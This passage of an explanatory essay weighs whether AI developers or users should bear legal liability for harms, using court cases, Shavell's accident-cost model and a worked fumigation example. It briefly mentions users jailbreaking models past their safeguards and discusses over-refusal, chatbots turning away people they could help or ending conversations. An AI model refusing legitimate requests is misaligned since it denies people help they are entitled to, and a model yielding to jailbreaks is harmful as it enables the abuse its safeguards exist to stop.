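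Users also know less about some products than about others. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) explains that holding users responsible assumes they can foresee the harm and stop it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a contract can have a lawyer read the draft before signing, but someone who leaves an AI agent working overnight may not learn what it did until the next morning.

Prosecutors have traditionally charged the person operating a technology, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they charged the distracted backup driver, not the car company. To convict a company of helping its customers commit crimes, they generally have to prove that it meant to help. They succeeded with a similar case against officers of Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution ads to disguise them. FedEx, by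 contrast, gave illegal online pharmacies the same service as its other customers. It allegedly kept shipping their drugs after several official warnings, but the Justice Department dropped its case against the company four days into the trial.

Few developers of general chatbots would be criminals by that standard, which is strict because a conviction can send people to prison. But a civil court can order a careless company to pay damages without deciding that it wanted anyone to get hurt.

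Punishment can also deter users. If developers paid for all the harm, a man who wanted to forge nude pictures of a colleague would have one less reason not to. When Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticised xAI for suing Terry Harwood, a reader replied that an indemnity claim against the user follows logically from Masnick's own view that users, not platforms, should be liable. Masnick's criticism only makes sense if building and promoting a tool carries some responsibility too.

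Deterrence depends on catching people. xAI's figures for 2026 amount to about one known arrest for every 300 reports it made. The real chance of arrest is probably higher, since one person can prompt many reports and some arrests come later. Police may also need the developer's help. In a lawsuit that Techdirt describes, a plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of sexual images of her as a child, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. She also alleges that xAI didn't respond when police asked for the images and for information that would have helped identify him. If she is right, xAI made it harder to punish him.

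Another argument for user responsibility is that developer liability has bad side effects. After Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced plans to monitor conversations more closely. Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) argues that liability regularly produces "more surveillance, more snitching, and less privacy for everyone". The loss of privacy matters because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else.

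But holding users responsible also requires surveillance, since someone has to find out who they are and what they asked for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer that blames a user for jailbreaking its model, or getting around its safeguards. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that they had done it, and perhaps also that its safeguards were good enough. It could hardly do this without records. By contrast, a model that refuses a dangerous request can prevent harm without anyone reporting the user.

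Liability may also lead to over-refusal, where a chatbot turns away people it could have helped. This is probably its most serious side effect. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* warns that companies will have their chatbots respond to any hint of distress by repeating a crisis-line number or ending the conversation. A jury sees the family of the user who died but never meets the people who felt better after a frank conversation, so a company has reason to choose the response that will look safest in court. Judges can ask jurors to weigh both groups, as the risk-utility test does, but jurors would still have to imagine the people who were helped.

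Holding developers liable for every use of their models could also harm open research. A university group that publishes a model can't monitor how others use it and couldn't pay a large damages award. The group would be safer not publishing, and other researchers would then lose the chance to study the model. This is a strong objection to liability for every use but a weaker one to a duty of reasonable care. Legislators can also exempt non-commercial work, as the European Union has done for some open-source software.

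Some scholars would shield either users or developers from some liability. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson proposes protecting users from negligence claims because he considers AI too complex and unpredictable for them. He imagines an elderly blogger who innocently publishes a scandalous falsehood generated by an AI system. Users who intentionally or recklessly used AI to commit a wrong would stay liable. Pearson expects the protection to give companies more reason to filter out careless uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would instead shield developers when users misuse their models. If a legislature adopted both ideas, the victim of a careless user might have nobody to sue.

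### Precautions on both sides

Economists who study accidents usually set aside who deserves blame and ask which rules keep the combined cost of harm and precautions lowest. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, describes a model in which two parties can each take care. His parties are an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a cyclist. With a developer and a user in their place, and the harm falling on somebody else, the aim is to choose *x* and *y* so as to minimise

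$$x + y + p(x,y)L$$

where *x* is the cost of the developer's precautions, *y* is the cost of the user's, *p* is the chance of harm given both, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Unlike a careless cyclist, who may get hurt himself, an AI user who harms a stranger may have no reason to be careful unless the law or his conscience gives him one.

Suppose a pest controller uses an AI system to plan fumigations, and a bad plan could poison the people next door and cause a $1,000,000 loss. He can pay a chemist $3,000 to check his plans. The developer can spend $8,000 on a safeguard that blocks dangerous mixtures. The figures are invented.

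| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 4% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| User only | $3,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $33,000 |
| Developer only | $8,000 | 1.5% | $15,000 | $23,000 |
| Both | $11,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $21,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of harm multiplied by $1,000,000. The safeguard accounts for most of the reduction in this loss, but the chemist is still worth hiring once the safeguard is in place, because a $3,000 check then reduces the expected loss by another $5,000.

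The pest controller would have no financial reason to hire the chemist if the developer had to pay for every poisoning, and the developer might not build the safeguard if only the pest controller had to pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that supply and use AI: when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party with nothing at stake will tend to spend too little on care.

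### Users who cannot pay

Suppose the pest controller has only $100,000 to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone in this position will treat a $1,000,000 liability as if it were $100,000, because he can't lose more than he has.

If the law makes him pay whenever someone is poisoned, he won't spend $3,000 on the chemist's check. With the safeguard in place, the check lowers the chance of harm by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.5% × $100,000 = $500 to him. Without the safeguard, it is worth $1,000.

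Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a careful person pays nothing even if harm occurs. Under this rule, without the safeguard, hiring the chemist would free the pest controller from a 4% chance of losing $100,000. That is worth $4,000 to him, so he would hire her. If the developer adds the safeguard, hiring her would free him from only a 1.5% chance of that loss, worth $1,500, so he would no longer pay for the check. A good safeguard can therefore make some users less careful.

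There is evidence from outside AI that people and firms take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of liability for environmental damage found strong signs of this effect.

Criminal penalties can help, because a person with no money can still go to prison. Suppose the pest controller could face prison for recklessness, and a prison sentence and his financial loss together would be as bad for him as losing $700,000. With the safeguard in place, the chemist's check is now worth 0.5% × $700,000 = $3,500 to him, so he pays for it. If he thought the authorities had only a 50% chance of catching him, it would be worth $1,750 and he would skip it again.

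The threat of prison gives the user a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to build the safeguard. The total cost is $33,000 if only the user is careful, $23,000 if only the developer builds the safeguard, and $21,000 if both act, so reaching the lowest total requires consequences for both.

The best economic argument for user responsibility is the exception for users who can pay in full for the harm they cause. Hay and Spier (2005) show in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that it then works best to make only the user liable. A pest-control company with plenty of money would hire the chemist and also pay the developer an extra $8,000 for the safeguard, because the safeguard would cut the company's expected liability by $20,000. The developer would build it without facing any liability. But few individuals could pay $1,000,000, and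 the argument assumes that buyers can judge how safe a product is, which most people can't do for a chatbot.

When users can't pay in full, Hay and Spier generally favour making them pay what they can and the manufacturer pay the rest. In this example, the developer would owe $900,000 after a poisoning. With a careful user, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected payments from $27,000 to $9,000, saving more than twice its $8,000 cost.

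This rule can backfire when most customers are harmless. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. 99% of customers cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. If the maker has to cover the harm, it must raise the price to $13. The harmless customers then leave, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous customers still buy. The numbers are extreme, and the example assumes the maker can't tell its customers apart. A developer that runs its own chatbot can sometimes identify dangerous customers and close their accounts.

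Lawmakers can also divide responsibility according to fault. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in certain discrimination cases, Colorado's new AI law divides it this way between developers and the organisations that use their systems. If each pays only its own share, the victim is not fully compensated when one of them is insolvent.

### When a safeguard costs more than it saves

Suppose the safeguard also blocks many legitimate treatments, and the lost work is worth $22,000. This raises the safeguard's cost to $30,000. The total cost would then be $45,000 with the safeguard alone and $43,000 with both the safeguard and the chemist, compared with $40,000 for doing nothing. Using the chemist alone is now the cheapest option, at $33,000, so the law should concentrate on making the user careful.

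The safeguard is worth having if it costs less than $20,000 when the user is careful, or up to $25,000 when nothing will make the user careful. Developers should therefore do more when their users are hard to influence.

A developer that had to pay for every poisoning might build the $30,000 safeguard anyway, because it would spend only $8,000 and save $20,000 in expected payments. Its customers would lose the other $22,000 in work, which is an example of the over-refusal problem. A negligence rule could avoid this if the court counted the lost work when deciding whether the developer should have built the safeguard.

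### Applying the model to chatbots

A suicidal teenager who uses a chatbot is both the user and the victim. He already stands to lose his life, so telling him he broke a usage policy or reducing the damages his parents can recover gives him hardly any extra reason to be careful. The model also assumes that people weigh costs and risks rationally, which someone in crisis may not be able to do. The developer, rather than the teenager, should bear most of the duty to prevent harm.

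What the developer should do is less clear. If ending a conversation with a suicidal user raises the chance of death, the developer shouldn't do it, even if it is easy. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* stresses how little anyone knows about suicide. That is a good reason to be cautious about blaming a chatbot for a particular death, and also a reason to expect developers, who have records of many such conversations, to help find out which responses work.

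When a criminal uses a model on the developer's servers, both can do a lot to prevent the crime. The criminal can decide not to commit it, and punishment can influence that decision. The developer receives his requests and can refuse them. *Operational Agency* suggests a sensible way to divide liability. The developer may not be liable if a user deliberately bypasses strong safeguards, but if the developer's own logs or risk assessments had already shown the danger, the law should treat the developer as having known about it.

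Criminals can also look for the developer with the weakest safeguards, as the stepfather in the Grok lawsuit allegedly did. One company's refusal then prevents less harm than it seems to, which is an argument for a legal minimum that applies to all developers. Industry custom might not be enough. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses a rule from the Bolam case that protects professionals who follow accepted practice, but only if the practice withstands "logical scrutiny". Under such a rule, developers couldn't excuse poor safeguards by pointing out that other developers' were also poor.

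A developer can't control what a criminal does with a model after downloading its weights. Hay and Spier point out that manufacturers usually can't control how people use a product after the sale, whereas employers can supervise and dismiss their workers. If users can remove an $8,000 safeguard so easily that it lowers the chance of a $1,000,000 loss only from 4% to 3.8%, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by just $2,000 and isn't worth building.

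The developer's main precautions therefore come before release, when it decides what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights. It should be responsible for those decisions. After release, the criminal and any company that has turned the weights into a product can do more than the developer to prevent harm. The licence may not help much, since Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce it. If the criminal is anonymous or has no money, the victim will probably get nothing, and anyone assessing open models should weigh that uncompensated harm against their benefits.

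Even for an ordinary product, it can be hard to decide which suppliers should answer for a crime. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made of fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all be responsible, and leave the question open. One way to apply the model is to ask what each company could have noticed or changed, and at what cost. A company that sells fuel to thousands of drivers, for example, could have done very little.

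### What the model leaves out

Shavell says he usually leaves fairness out to keep the analysis simple. He also mostly ignores who ends up richer or poorer, because governments can correct that through taxes. But a tax system won't compensate a particular woman poisoned by the fumigation. If the developer and the pest controller both took proper care, there would still be a 1% chance of harm, and under a negligence rule she would bear the whole loss. In the model, this is no worse than making the developer pay, since the total loss is the same. Many people would disagree, especially if the developer had made a lot of money from the system.

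The model also leaves out what people deserve. Under it, a murderer should be punished only if this would prevent enough future harm to justify the punishment. Most people think that someone who uses a chatbot to plan a murder deserves punishment regardless.

Rights raise a similar problem. Having staff read every private conversation might prevent enough harm to lower the total cost, but users could still reasonably object that the company has no right to read them. An economist could add a dollar value for lost privacy, but the answer would then depend heavily on which value they chose.

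Even the ordinary numbers are uncertain, because nobody knows the chance that a given chatbot will contribute to a death, or exactly how much a new safeguard would reduce it. In the original example, with a careful user, the $8,000 safeguard is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 0.8 percentage points. The table uses an estimate of two points. If one expert estimated two points and another estimated half a point, the first would recommend the safeguard and the second would advise against it.

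The law can influence who has to make these estimates. Shavell explains that under strict liability a court needs to know only how large the loss was, and the party that pays has a reason to work out which precautions are worthwhile. Under a negligence rule, the court has to judge the precautions itself and may miss some that are hard to observe, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its model. This is a reason to hold developers strictly liable, since they know their systems best. But a developer that pays for every harm may refuse too many requests because it ignores the loss to the people it turns away, which is a reason to prefer negligence. Developers could make it easier to choose between the two rules by publishing how often their safeguards fail and how many harmless requests they block.
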